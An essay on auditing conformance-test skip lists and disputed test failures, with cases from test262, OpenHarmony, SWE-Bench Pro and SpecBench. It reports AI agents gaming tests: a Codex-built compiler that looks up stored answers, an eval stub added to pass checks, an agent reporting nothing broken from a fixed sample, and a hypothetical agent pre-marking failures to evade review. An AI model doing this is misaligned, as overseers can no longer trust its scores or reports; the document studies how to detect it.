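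A clause can also require something that looks like a mistake. The revised fifth edition, ES5.1, required implementers to apply the current summer-time rules to past dates. TC39's *ES5.1 should not require incorrect daylight savings treatment* is a request to change this. Under the rules in force when ES5.1 came out, 1 April 2000 in California counted as summer time, although the clocks there didn't change until the next day. An agent that checked only a historical calendar would call a faithful ES5.1 test wrong.

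If the clause is ambiguous, reading it can't settle the claim, and a reader may also miss an exception in another section. The agent should therefore quote the relevant steps, give the edition and section number, and follow any references to other parts of the specification.

### Reducing the test

A test file may contain many checks and call helper functions from other files. The reviewer should remove everything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure, then state the failure in one sentence, such as "for the input 7, the test expects A and the engine returns B". The reviewer should then check whether the clause requires A.

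Reducing the test can also show that the failure is unrelated to the test's subject. For example, a sorting test may fail because the engine can't parse newer syntax in the file. The test is then a poor check of sorting, but the engine may still lack a required feature.

The main risk in reducing a failing test to a short script is removing the condition that causes the failure. A report in the bug tracker for Qt, an application toolkit with its own JavaScript engine, describes a date test that began to fail on 11 March, when US clocks changed. The report includes a reduced script, but anyone who ran it in another season or time zone might have seen it pass. A reduced script should come with the date, time zone and other settings needed to reproduce the failure.

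### Running the test on other implementations

A test is more likely to be wrong if several independent engines fail it in the same way. If one engine passes, the test is possible to pass. Neither result proves what the clause requires, because engines can share a mistake or follow an outdated rule.

According to an earlier comment in the Firefox thread, Chrome 35 failed only five tests. If later versions of Chrome did about as well, Chrome passed most of the 39 tests whose failures Walden didn't blame on Firefox. An engine can pass an outdated test by keeping the old behaviour.

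Agreement means little if the implementations share code. Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, uses the same V8 engine as Chrome, so the two should count as one engine. Different engines may also depend on the same operating system. The request about summer time lists ten results for 1 April 2000 in the US Pacific time zone. They are in minutes behind UTC, the world's reference time:

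| Operating system | 420 (summer time) | 480 (winter time) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox, Opera, Safari, Node | None |
| Debian | None | Node |
| Mac | Safari | Chrome, Firefox |

A reviewer who tested only on Windows would have found all six programs in agreement. But Chrome, Firefox and Node each gave a different answer on another system, so they were probably relying on Windows for the time-zone rules.

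Differences between implementations need interpretation too. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that compared agents' code with reference solutions. Reviewers could confirm that the agent's code was incorrect in only 28.6% of the cases where the two behaved differently, and they couldn't decide most of the others.

### Searching upstream's records

The test suite's maintainers may already have corrected the test, or rejected the same complaint and explained why. Either saves the reviewer work. An open issue is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone else had the same doubt. If nobody has filed an issue, that means little for a new test, but it counts against the claim if many engines have run the test for years.

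A test's presence in another project's exclusion file doesn't prove that the test is wrong. For example, an old V8 file in a code review published by Chromium lists Date tests that fail in the Central European time zone. Their heading is "needs investigation", so an agent that cited the file as proof that the tests are wrong would be misrepresenting it.

Reviewers also need to check which version of a test an issue is about. An old complaint may have been right about a test that upstream has since rewritten.

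### Stating what would refute the claim

A reviewer can check the claim "the test is too strict" once the agent adds a specific reason, such as "because a conforming engine may return 2 here". The reviewer can then look for a clause in the specification that forbids 2. The agent should write that reason down before anyone runs the deciding experiment, because it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

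A claim that is consistent with an experiment's result isn't necessarily true. If an agent says that a test depends on the time zone, and the test fails in both London and Paris, the experiment hardly tests the claim, because an ordinary engine fault would also make the test fail in both cities.

### How likely a failing test is to be wrong

The same claim deserves more or less trust depending on how complete the implementation is. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a suite has 10,000 tests, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. An implementation fails 90% of the wrong tests, which is 90 failures. If it also fails 5% of the 9,900 valid tests, that adds 495 failures. The chance that a randomly chosen failing test is wrong is then:

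90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

If the developers fix most of the faults, the implementation might fail only 0.5% of the valid tests. About 50 valid tests would then fail, along with the same 90 wrong ones, and the chance that a failing test is wrong would rise to 65%. Claims that a test is wrong therefore become more credible as an implementation nears completion, because fixing the real faults leaves the wrong tests as a larger share of the failures.

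Firefox's 53 failures loosely fit this pattern. Walden attributed 39 of them (74%) to causes other than engine faults. But most of the 39 came from the browser environment, and Walden skimmed the list and relied partly on memory.

A second engine can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose it has a 90% chance of failing the test if the test is wrong and a 10% chance if the test is valid. In the 5% case, both engines would fail 81 wrong tests and about 50 valid ones:

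| Evidence | First engine fails 5% of valid tests | First engine fails 0.5% of valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| First engine fails the test | 15% | 65% |
| Second engine fails it too | 62% | 94% |
| Second engine passes it | 2% | 17% |

These figures assume the engines are independent. If the second engine shares much of the first one's code, it might have a 60% chance of failing any valid test that the first one fails. In that case, if it also fails this test, the 15% rises only to 21%.

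The table also assumes a randomly chosen failure, but an agent chooses which tests to dispute. If it disputes every failure, its claims add no information, and the chance that a disputed test is wrong stays at 15%. If it instead disputes 80% of the wrong tests it fails and 10% of the valid ones, it disputes 72 wrong tests and about 50 valid ones, so a disputed test is wrong 59% of the time. An agent's record on earlier claims is therefore useful evidence about its next one.

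### JSSE's disputed tests

JSSE, the JavaScript engine that Claude Code wrote, has eight disputed tests that show when the agreement of engines helps and when it misleads.

Six of the tests rely on variable leakage, where code in one place creates a variable that code elsewhere can then use. The specification forbids this leakage in strict mode, and Node fails the tests too, so the claim that the tests are at fault is strong. The specification is the better evidence, because Node might have failed for some other reason, and because an AI model that has learned from the public code of V8, Node's engine, may not write a fully independent engine. If the six tests do work in normal mode, upstream could mark them to run only in that mode and keep the rest of what they check.

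The other two contradict a test in the main part of test262. An engine can't satisfy both sides, so at least one side must be wrong for any given version of the specification. The main test reflects a recent change that no major engine had implemented, so an engine that follows the new text will pass the main test and fail the other two, while the major engines do the opposite.

A majority vote would give the wrong answer in this case. Under the illustrative figures, if one established engine passed the two tests, the chance that the tests are wrong would fall from 15% to 2%. The mistake is assuming that an engine fails 90% of wrong tests, because engines that haven't adopted a change will nearly always pass a test that requires the old behaviour.

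Before counting engines, a reviewer should therefore check whether the clause has changed recently. If it has, the verdict depends on which edition the conformance claim covers. The two tests are wrong for the new text but may be right for an earlier edition.

### OpenHarmony's claim about Chinese time

OpenHarmony is an open-source operating system with its own JavaScript engine. One of its exclusion files, GitCode's *Known failure list for test262-other-fastverify-x64-int*, leaves out six Date tests. According to a comment in the file, the tests wrongly assume that China's time was 8 hours and 5 minutes ahead of UTC from 1900 to 1927, when it was 8 hours, 5 minutes and 43 seconds ahead.

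The stated reason for the skip is that the tests are wrong, and the comment is specific enough to check. It gives the correct offset but the wrong period. IANA's *tzdb data for Asia and environs*, part of the standard time zone database, has Shanghai at 8:05:43 only until 1901 and at 8:00 after that, and a newer copy has the same entry. The comment's dates may come from older data, since a message in ICANN's *Chinese timezones* (2006) shows Shanghai keeping its local time until 1928.

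Sputnik's *S15.9.3.1 A5 T5* (2009) tests creating a date from six numbers. The wrong period does not affect it because its only early dates are 31 December 1899 and 1 January 1900, when Shanghai was still at UTC+8:05:43.

The more serious problem is that the tests contain no Chinese offset. They use a helper function, found in a copy published by Mozilla, that gets the engine's own offset for a date and checks that it agrees with how the engine converted that date.

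Midnight in Shanghai on 1 January 1900 came 29,143 seconds before midnight UTC. If the engine reports the offset as 485.7167 minutes, the helper gets 29,143 seconds and the test passes. If the engine drops the seconds and reports 485 minutes, the helper gets 29,100 seconds, which is 43 seconds too few, and the test fails.

This is probably what happened. The 485 minutes equal the "8 hours and 5 minutes" that the comment attributes to the tests, so the developers may have mistaken their own engine's answer for an assumption in the test.

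The specification doesn't allow the engine to drop the seconds. Netscape's *15.9.5.22.js* (1998), a test of getTimezoneOffset, quotes the rule. The function subtracts local time from UTC and divides the result by the number of milliseconds in a minute, without rounding. According to MDN's *Date.prototype.getTimezoneOffset()*, the method for working out local time is implementation-defined, but an engine still can't use 8:05:43 to convert a date and then report 8:05 as the offset for the same date.

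Running the tests on Chrome could mislead the reviewer. According to a comment in a copy of the date-fns library published by NetApp (2025), Chrome 67 used historical offsets that included seconds but reported them in whole minutes. For example, it reported 57 minutes for Prague before October 1891 instead of 57 minutes and 44 seconds. If Chrome still does this, it will also fail the six tests in the Shanghai time zone, and the matching failures will make a false claim look more credible.

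Upstream's history could also mislead the reviewer, because it includes reports of a time zone fault that has since been fixed. TC39's *Date tests using static values for verification are failing erroneously outside of PST time zone* concerns a 2013 version of one of the six tests. That version compared local dates with fixed values, so it was wrong in most of the world. The six tests are also among the 14 failures that Walden blamed on Firefox, and another contributor replied that they were broken outside Pacific time. But the helper, which dates from 2015, removes the dependence on Pacific time. OpenHarmony's file also lists tests of private class methods, which joined the language in 2022, so its copy of the suite is almost certainly newer than the helper.

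The explanation that the engine drops seconds could still be wrong, since it rests on the tests and the comment rather than on a run of OpenHarmony's engine. The developers can check it by changing the computer's time zone:

| Time zone | Offset on 1 January 1900 | If the tests assume 8:05 | If the engine drops seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTC | 0:00:00 | Fail | Pass |
| Taipei | 8:00:00 | Fail | Pass |
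| Hong Kong | 7:36:42 | Fail | Fail by 42 seconds |
| Shanghai | 8:05:43 | Fail | Fail by 43 seconds |

A pass in Taipei would refute the comment. A failure there would refute the explanation that the engine only drops seconds.

The six tests should count as failures until someone finds better evidence. Few users will care about 43 seconds in 1900, and some programs may rely on getting whole minutes, but excluding the tests also loses useful checks. Nine of the 12 checks in the test with six numbers concern dates from 1969 onwards, when Chinese time had no odd seconds.

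### Engineers and agents as reviewers

An OpenAI audit shows how far human and AI reviewers can differ about faulty tests. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July 2026 audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade coding agents' changes to real software projects.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents examined each one several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task:

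| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% of all tasks | 9.4% of all tasks |

Both groups reviewed the same 286 tasks, so they must have agreed that at least 163 were broken. The engineers therefore supported at least 82% of the agent-assisted findings. OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap, but this refers to agreement on the category of fault. Reviewers can agree that a task is broken but disagree about why, and in a conformance suite the reason determines whether to repair the test or drop it.

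The audit doesn't show which group was right. The engineers may have found faults that the agents missed, or they may have been too strict. The audit also can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the other 445. If 10% of those were broken, the engineers' share would rise from 34% to about 40%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An agent might cite this figure to support a claim that a test262 test is wrong, but it shouldn't be carried over to a mature conformance suite, for several reasons:

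- The tests have a different purpose. SWE-Bench Pro takes them from changes to real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular solution. A conformance test is supposed to accept every solution that the specification allows.
- The instructions are less complete. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. A conformance suite has a detailed specification that anyone can compare with the test.
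- "Broken" covers more. OpenAI includes tests that check too little, which give an implementation no excuse for failing.
- The unit is different. One bad test can break a whole task, so the share of broken tasks can be much higher than the share of wrong tests.
- Fewer independent teams have checked the tests. Developers of competing engines have spent years looking for mistakes in test262.

The assumed share of wrong tests has a large effect on the result. If 30% of the 10,000 tests in the earlier example were wrong instead of 1%, the chance that a failing test is wrong would rise from 15% to 89%. Assuming a high share may be reasonable for a new suite, especially one that an agent wrote, but the reviewer needs evidence from that suite.

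### A second AI model as the reviewer

A second AI model can read clauses, reduce tests and search old issues far faster than a person. The main danger is that it may share the first model's misreading, especially if both are copies of the same model.

Suppose, again for illustration, that half of an agent's claims are right, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct claims. An independent reviewer accepts 10% of the false ones. Another reviewer shares the agent's misreading in half of the false claims, always accepts those, and accepts 10% of the rest. It therefore accepts 55% of the false claims:

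| Reviewers who all accept the claim | Chance the claim is right if they are independent | Chance the claim is right if they share the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 62% |
| Three | 99.9% | 59% |

Adding reviewers with the same weakness doesn't help. The figure even falls slightly, because each extra reviewer rejects some correct claims while all three accept the shared mistake.

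Yao and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring runnable evidence. Their system, TestJack, looks for faults in code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. One agent lists the written requirements and writes new tests for those the code may violate. Each test must fail on the code under review and pass on a reference solution. A second agent then judges each test from the written requirements alone and rejects any test that checks for something they don't require.

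TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. A disputed failure is the opposite problem, but a reviewer can use the same method by having an agent that hasn't seen the disputed test write a new one from the specification clause. If the new test expects the same result as the old one, the claim that the old one is wrong is less likely to be true. If it expects a different result, the reviewer can check that difference against the specification.

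TestJack's reference solution provides a check that doesn't depend on either agent's reading. Conformance projects usually have no solution that everyone accepts as correct. Other engines are the closest substitute, but JSSE's two outdated tests show that those engines can all be wrong at once.

Reviewers can also reduce shared mistakes by controlling what the second model sees. If it reads a persuasive argument that the test is wrong, it may accept the argument without checking it. Reviewers should first give it only the clause and the reduced program, and ask what result the specification requires. OpenAI's engineers similarly judged each task themselves before they looked at the automated analysis. A model from another company is probably a better choice than a second copy of the same one, although models from different companies may have learned from the same public discussions.

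Developers can measure how often a reviewer accepts bad arguments by asking the first agent to argue that 20 clearly valid tests are wrong, then mixing those arguments with real claims. If the reviewer accepts 11 of the 20, its approval is very weak evidence that a test is wrong. Developers should also include some tests that really are wrong, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects every claim would look perfect. They can easily find such tests among those that upstream has repaired, but recent repairs are better because older ones may be in the model's training data.

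A reviewer that does well on these checks may still do poorly on ambiguous clauses, where there are no clear answers to test it against. If two models interpret such a clause differently, a person should read it and, if it still seems unclear, ask upstream. If the models agree, that is a reason to send a report upstream, but not enough to remove the test from the score.

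## Auditing a whole skip list and reporting the score

A large project may exclude hundreds of tests, and a reviewer rarely has time to investigate each one. A faster audit begins by checking that the passes, failures and exclusions in the log add up to the number of tests in the upstream release. If the total is too small, the runner has left out tests without recording them.

The test runner for the JavaScript engine JSSE silently omitted the tests in test262's staging directory, where contributors can put tests that haven't been through the suite's full review. There may be good reasons to leave such tests out of a score, but a reviewer who read only a list of JSSE's skips wouldn't have known they were missing. Comparing the totals would have revealed the omission.

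### Checking groups and broad patterns

The reviewer should then group the exclusions by reason, because one decision often settles a whole group. For example, if developers exclude 30 tests because following the standard would slow their engine down, all 30 count as failures.

Lines in a skip list can differ greatly in how many tests they remove. In Apache's published copy of an exclusion file for the QuickJS engine, the line `Temporal=skip` removes every test of the Temporal library. Another line removes the whole internationalization directory, while three others remove only one test each.

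In js262-faceoff, the contest run by Seconds_0, Temporal accounts for about 9,206 of the 91,280 cases. A mistake about the one skip-list line that covers Temporal could matter more than mistakes about thousands of single tests, and a random sample of lines would probably miss it. Reviewers should check every line that covers many tests.

It helps to have the runner print the tests that each line matches, since a pattern may cover tests that its stated reason doesn't. Some lines may also do nothing. In the QuickJS file, a directory under the heading "slow tests" is commented out with a #, so its tests still run.

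### Sampling the remaining entries

Suppose that a suite has 10,000 tests and a skip list names 1,000 of them one by one. A reviewer draws 60 entries at random and finds that all 60 are sound. If 5% of the list were unsound, each draw would have about a 95% chance of landing on a sound entry. The chance of 60 sound entries in a row would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen entries from the skip list and finds them all sound, they can say with 95% confidence that the unsound share of the list is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 60 entries, that limit is about 5%.

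For this list, 5% means about 50 entries, or 0.5% of the suite. Suppose the implementation passes 8,820 of the 9,000 tests that remain, for a score of 98.0%. The table shows how far the score could fall if the reviewer put the unsound entries back as failures:

| Unsound entries in the sample of 60 | Upper limit for the list, at 95% confidence | Entries affected | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
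| 0 | 4.9% | 49 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 77 | 97.2% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 124 | 96.7% |

A reviewer who finds an unsound entry should also search the list for others with the same reason, since they probably share the fault.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every unsound entry. If the reviewer notices only half of them, up to about 10% of the list could be unsound.

The 5% also applies to the list as a whole, not to each group in it. If the stated reason for 200 of the 1,000 entries is that the test is wrong, a sample of 60 will include only about 12 of them. If all 12 are sound, reviewers can conclude only that at most 22% of that group is unsound. Reviewers should take a separate sample from any group they have reason to distrust.

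The sample has to be random, and someone other than the list's author should draw it after the list is final. For example, in a later round of js262-faceoff, eight agent runs started from the same engine and tried to fix its remaining failures without breaking any test that already passed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of 3,000 cases and reported that nothing was broken, but the full check found 128 broken cases, none of which were in the sample.

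A random sample of that size would have missed all 128 only about 1.4% of the time. But the script chose the same evenly spaced cases every time, so running it again gave no new information. An agent that fixed every fault found in the sample would still be left with faults outside it. Seconds_0 switched to random samples in the next round.

Even a random sample can't show that a list has no unsound entries. In that next round, another Opus 4.7 run passed a check of 8,000 cases, but the full check then found nine broken ones. A random sample of 8,000 has a 44% chance of missing all nine.

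### Giving the score as a range

If developers publish the score with and without the excluded tests, as Moddable does for XS, readers can treat the two figures as a range, which in the example is 88.2% to 98.0%. A reader who trusts none of the exclusions can use the lower figure. If an audit of 60 entries finds no unjustified exclusions, the range narrows to between 97.5% and 98.0%, at 95% confidence.

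A wide range often comes from one large feature. Seconds_0 ran QuickJS-ng through the contest's tests for comparison, and it passed 78,710 cases, or 86.2%. If it passes none of the Temporal cases, removing them would raise its score to 95.9%. As with XS, the lower figure is closer to the correct score for the 2027 edition of JavaScript, and the higher one is closer for the 2026 edition.

Developers should report the conformance claim, the suite's version, the number of tests excluded for each reason, and the tests whose status is still in dispute.

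### Fixing the denominator in advance

Seconds_0 avoided most arguments about exclusions by settling the denominator before scoring any engine. The same rules then applied to every contestant:

| Tests | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The internationalization, Annex B and staging directories | Excluded | Outside the contest's announced scope |
| Two files for scripts that may not pause and wait | Removed | The contest runs engines as ordinary processes, which can pause |
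| 224 cases that need several threads | Kept | Everyone has the same denominator, although nobody was expected to pass these |
| Cases that never ran | Counted as failures | A scoring run that crashes can't raise the pass fraction |

Like JSSE's runner, the contest leaves out the staging directory, but Seconds_0 discloses this.

Keeping the 224 cases lowers each contestant's score very little. Removing them would have raised the score of Claude Fable 5's engine only from 97.71% to 97.95%. Keeping them also meant that no one had to decide, after seeing the results, which tests were too hard to count.

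A fixed denominator makes scores comparable, but they still don't fully measure conformance. Seconds_0 acknowledges this and lists the contest's departures from test262's rules. For instance, when a program is faulty, the runner checks that the engine reports the right type of error but not that it reports it in the right phase.

### A scoreboard of 300 tests

rose-ash is a software project with a JavaScript engine that AI agents help to write. In April 2026, its scoreboard showed 202 of 300 tests passing, or 67.3%, next to 1,597 skips:

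| Category | All tests | Skipped | Run | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 327 | 227 | 100 | 82 |
| Number | 340 | 240 | 100 | 77 |
| String | 1,223 | 1,123 | 100 | 43 |
| String iterators | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,897 | 1,597 | 300 | 202 |

Exactly 100 tests ran in each of the three large categories. Ordinary reasons for exclusion would be unlikely to leave the same round number three times, so the skips probably come from a limit on the number of tests per category. If so, counting them as failures, which gives a pass rate of only 10.6%, makes the score look more inflated than it is.

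rose-ash's *js-on-sx*, a change to the test runner, explains the number. It added an option that limits how many tests run in each category and records the rest as skips. An earlier run of the Math tests without a limit skipped only 39, so about 188 of the 227 Math skips probably come from the limit. Most of the skips are therefore a way to save time, not claims about the tests. Each skip has a reason inside the runner, but the scoreboard adds them all together, so a reader can't tell the two kinds apart.

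This sample isn't random, though sampling is a good way to estimate a score. According to rose-ash's *test262-runner*, an earlier version of the program, the runner sorts the tests by file path. With the limit on, it runs the first 100 it can in each category.

It is unclear how much the order matters. rose-ash's *scoreboard* records a rise from 36.4% to 39.3% when the limit dropped from 150 tests per category to 100, but the agents had also changed the engine between the two runs. For Math, the order may have made little difference. The change log, rose-ash (2026), gives a Math score of 39.6% from about that time, which would match 114 passes out of the 288 tests that could run, compared with 36.7% for the first 150.

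The weighting affects the score more, because the 67.3% counts each category equally even though String has almost two-thirds of the tests and the lowest pass rate. If the 100 tests from each category were representative, the pass rate weighted by category size would be about 56%.

Using the same 300 tests every time can also bias the score, because the agents can see which ones fail and work on those. On 24 April, the number of passes rose from 118 to 162 in four hours. One of the changes in that period was an eval function that just returns the text it is given instead of running it as code. The agents added it because many tests only check that eval exists or give it something simple. The pass rate on tests outside the 300 may not have risen as much. Developers can avoid this bias by drawing a new random sample for each score they publish.

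The project's later results also show why a report should include the runner's settings. rose-ash's *test262 scoreboard* (2026) describes a run in which 85 of 99 String tests timed out at a five-second limit because four copies of the engine were competing for the processor. With a 15-second limit, 65 of the 99 passed.

### What each entry should record

A reviewer can check an entry quickly if it gives the ground for the exclusion, the relevant clause, a link to the upstream issue, the date and an expiry condition. ChromiumOS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, has a file of expected failures for the Vulkan graphics suite that comes partway. In the file, published by Chromium, a comment on one test describes it as "buggy in the CTS" (the conformance test suite):

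| Field | In the ChromiumOS entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The test is wrong | To know what evidence to look for |
| Clause | Missing | To compare the test with the requirement |
| Upstream issue | A link to Khronos's tracker | To see whether the maintainers agree |
| Date | Missing | To know which version of the test the claim is about |
| Expiry | "the next CTS release" | To know when to check again |

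The expiry condition is useful but vague, because someone who reads the undated comment two years later can't tell which release was "next". A version number would solve this.

The neighbouring entries show why the reason for a skip matters. All three tests are marked "Fail". The next update of Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, should fix the failure in the entry after this one, which suggests that the fault is in the driver and that the failure should count. The entry before this one has no comment, and it should also count as a failure until someone supplies a reason.

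Entries that skip a test because the test is wrong need an expiry condition, since the suite's maintainers often repair such tests. A status report on test262 by Ecma International (2012) lists 73 invalid tests that the maintainers had fixed and restored, and only a handful that they had removed. Developers who had permanently skipped those 73 tests would have missed the repaired versions. When an entry expires, its test should count as a failure until someone checks the entry and renews it.

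### Running the excluded tests anyway

Developers should keep running excluded tests where they can, and leave them out only when calculating the score. If an excluded test unexpectedly passes, its skip list entry may be out of date.

A stale entry does little harm unless the fault returns. The test will then fail again and nobody will notice, because the entry still permits the failure. Prompt removal of the entry lets the test catch the fault if it comes back.

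An unexpected pass needs a quick check before anyone deletes its skip-list entry. A flaky test may pass once by chance. A test that the upstream maintainers consider wrong may start to pass because an agent has changed the code to satisfy it, in which case the pass reveals a new fault.

Some tests crash the program or the whole machine, so developers can't run them with the others. ANGLE is the software that Chrome uses to translate web pages' graphics commands for the computer's own graphics system. According to ANGLE's *Handling Test Failures*, developers working with one large set of tests mark persistent failures as FAIL and use SKIP for tests that crash. But ANGLE's own end-to-end tests don't allow the FAIL mark, so developers have to skip tests that merely fail, and they aren't warned if one starts passing. Teams in this position can occasionally run the skipped tests separately, one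 by one, so that a crash doesn't affect the other results.

### Expectation changes without a human reviewer

ANGLE's developers can change the expected results of these tests without human approval, as long as the change includes nothing else. The author names a bot as reviewer and copies in a human. The bot approves the change after about a minute, and the author can then submit it.

The main benefit of suppressing a failure without waiting for review is speed. ANGLE automatically takes in new versions of other software, such as the tools for Vulkan, and one new test failure can block an update. The developer on duty usually suppresses the failure at once and files a bug so that updates can continue. A developer whose own change breaks a test would typically fix the fault before submitting. Waiting for a reviewer to approve one line in an expectations file would slow everyone down and might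 add little.

The rule is riskier if an agent writes the changes. Suppose an agent's new optimization breaks 12 tests. The agent first submits a change that marks those tests as expected failures, and the bot approves it. The agent then submits the optimization, and the person who reviews it sees no unexpected failures. The person copied in on the first change might notice the problem, but only if they read it carefully, and an agent could submit dozens of these changes in a day.

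A bot could prevent this case by running the test on the current code, without the agent's unfinished work, before approving a new expected failure. If the test passes there, the agent's change is probably causing the failure, and a person should decide what to do. When an update causes the failure, the bot would run the test with only the update applied, so the developer on duty could still act quickly. Automatically approved entries could also expire after a week unless a person renewed them.

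ANGLE's instructions also describe a stricter rule for WebGL expectations, which are in Chromium's code. Anyone who changes them needs approval from one of the file's owners. Developers should use the Skip mark there "very sparingly", for catastrophic failures such as one that ends the whole test run. A team could apply this rule to its agents and keep the faster rule for people.

### What tests from outside the suite add

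Even a perfect audit of the skip list can't reveal faults the suite never tests for. Reviewers need other tests to find those faults, preferably ones the agent hasn't seen.

*SpecBench* compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. The visible tests mostly check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them without adding new requirements. Agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their hidden scores varied widely. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together.

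In the most extreme case, the agent, Codex, produced a C compiler that only looked up each test in a table and printed the stored answer. Codex had filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it ranked programs by their visible scores.

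*SpecBench* treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking, or gaming the tests. This is a little too strong, since the hidden tests are also harder, and an imperfect program would do worse on them even without any gaming. *SpecBench* also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. But whatever causes the gap, it matters to anyone reading a conformance score, because the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

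A respected suite can lack a whole kind of test, as the compiler that Carlini built with Claude shows. The compiler passed about 99% of GCC's torture suite, a collection of over 900 demanding C programs (*SpecBench* reports that it passed all of them). On *SpecBench*'s own compiler tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The tests expect a compiler to reject these programs. C often requires only a warning, but Carlini's compiler accepted them without one. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so it contained no tests of this kind to pass, fail or skip.

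Random testing found a different set of faults in the same compiler. Regehr (2026) reports results from Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. YARPGen also predicts what each program should print. Because Csmith has no such prediction, testers compare the output from two compilers, or from two modes of one compiler. In the first trials, Carlini's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

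Regehr, whose research group developed both tools, used YARPGen to look for more faults. After reducing each failing program to a few lines, Regehr had Codex repair the compiler. Most of the faults were basic errors in implementing C's rules. For example, the compiler could treat −8 as a negative number where the rules for unsigned 32-bit integers make it 4,294,967,288. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no further errors.

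The result is partly reassuring. Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialized for its original tests to repair, but 11 fairly small changes were enough for these tools. By the same calculation as for the 60 skip list entries, 200,000 clean results show with 95% confidence that the repaired compiler gets at most about 0.0015% of each tool's programs wrong. That figure covers only the part of C that the tools generate. It also doesn't measure whether the compiler now reports invalid programs, because both tools look for valid programs that compile incorrectly.
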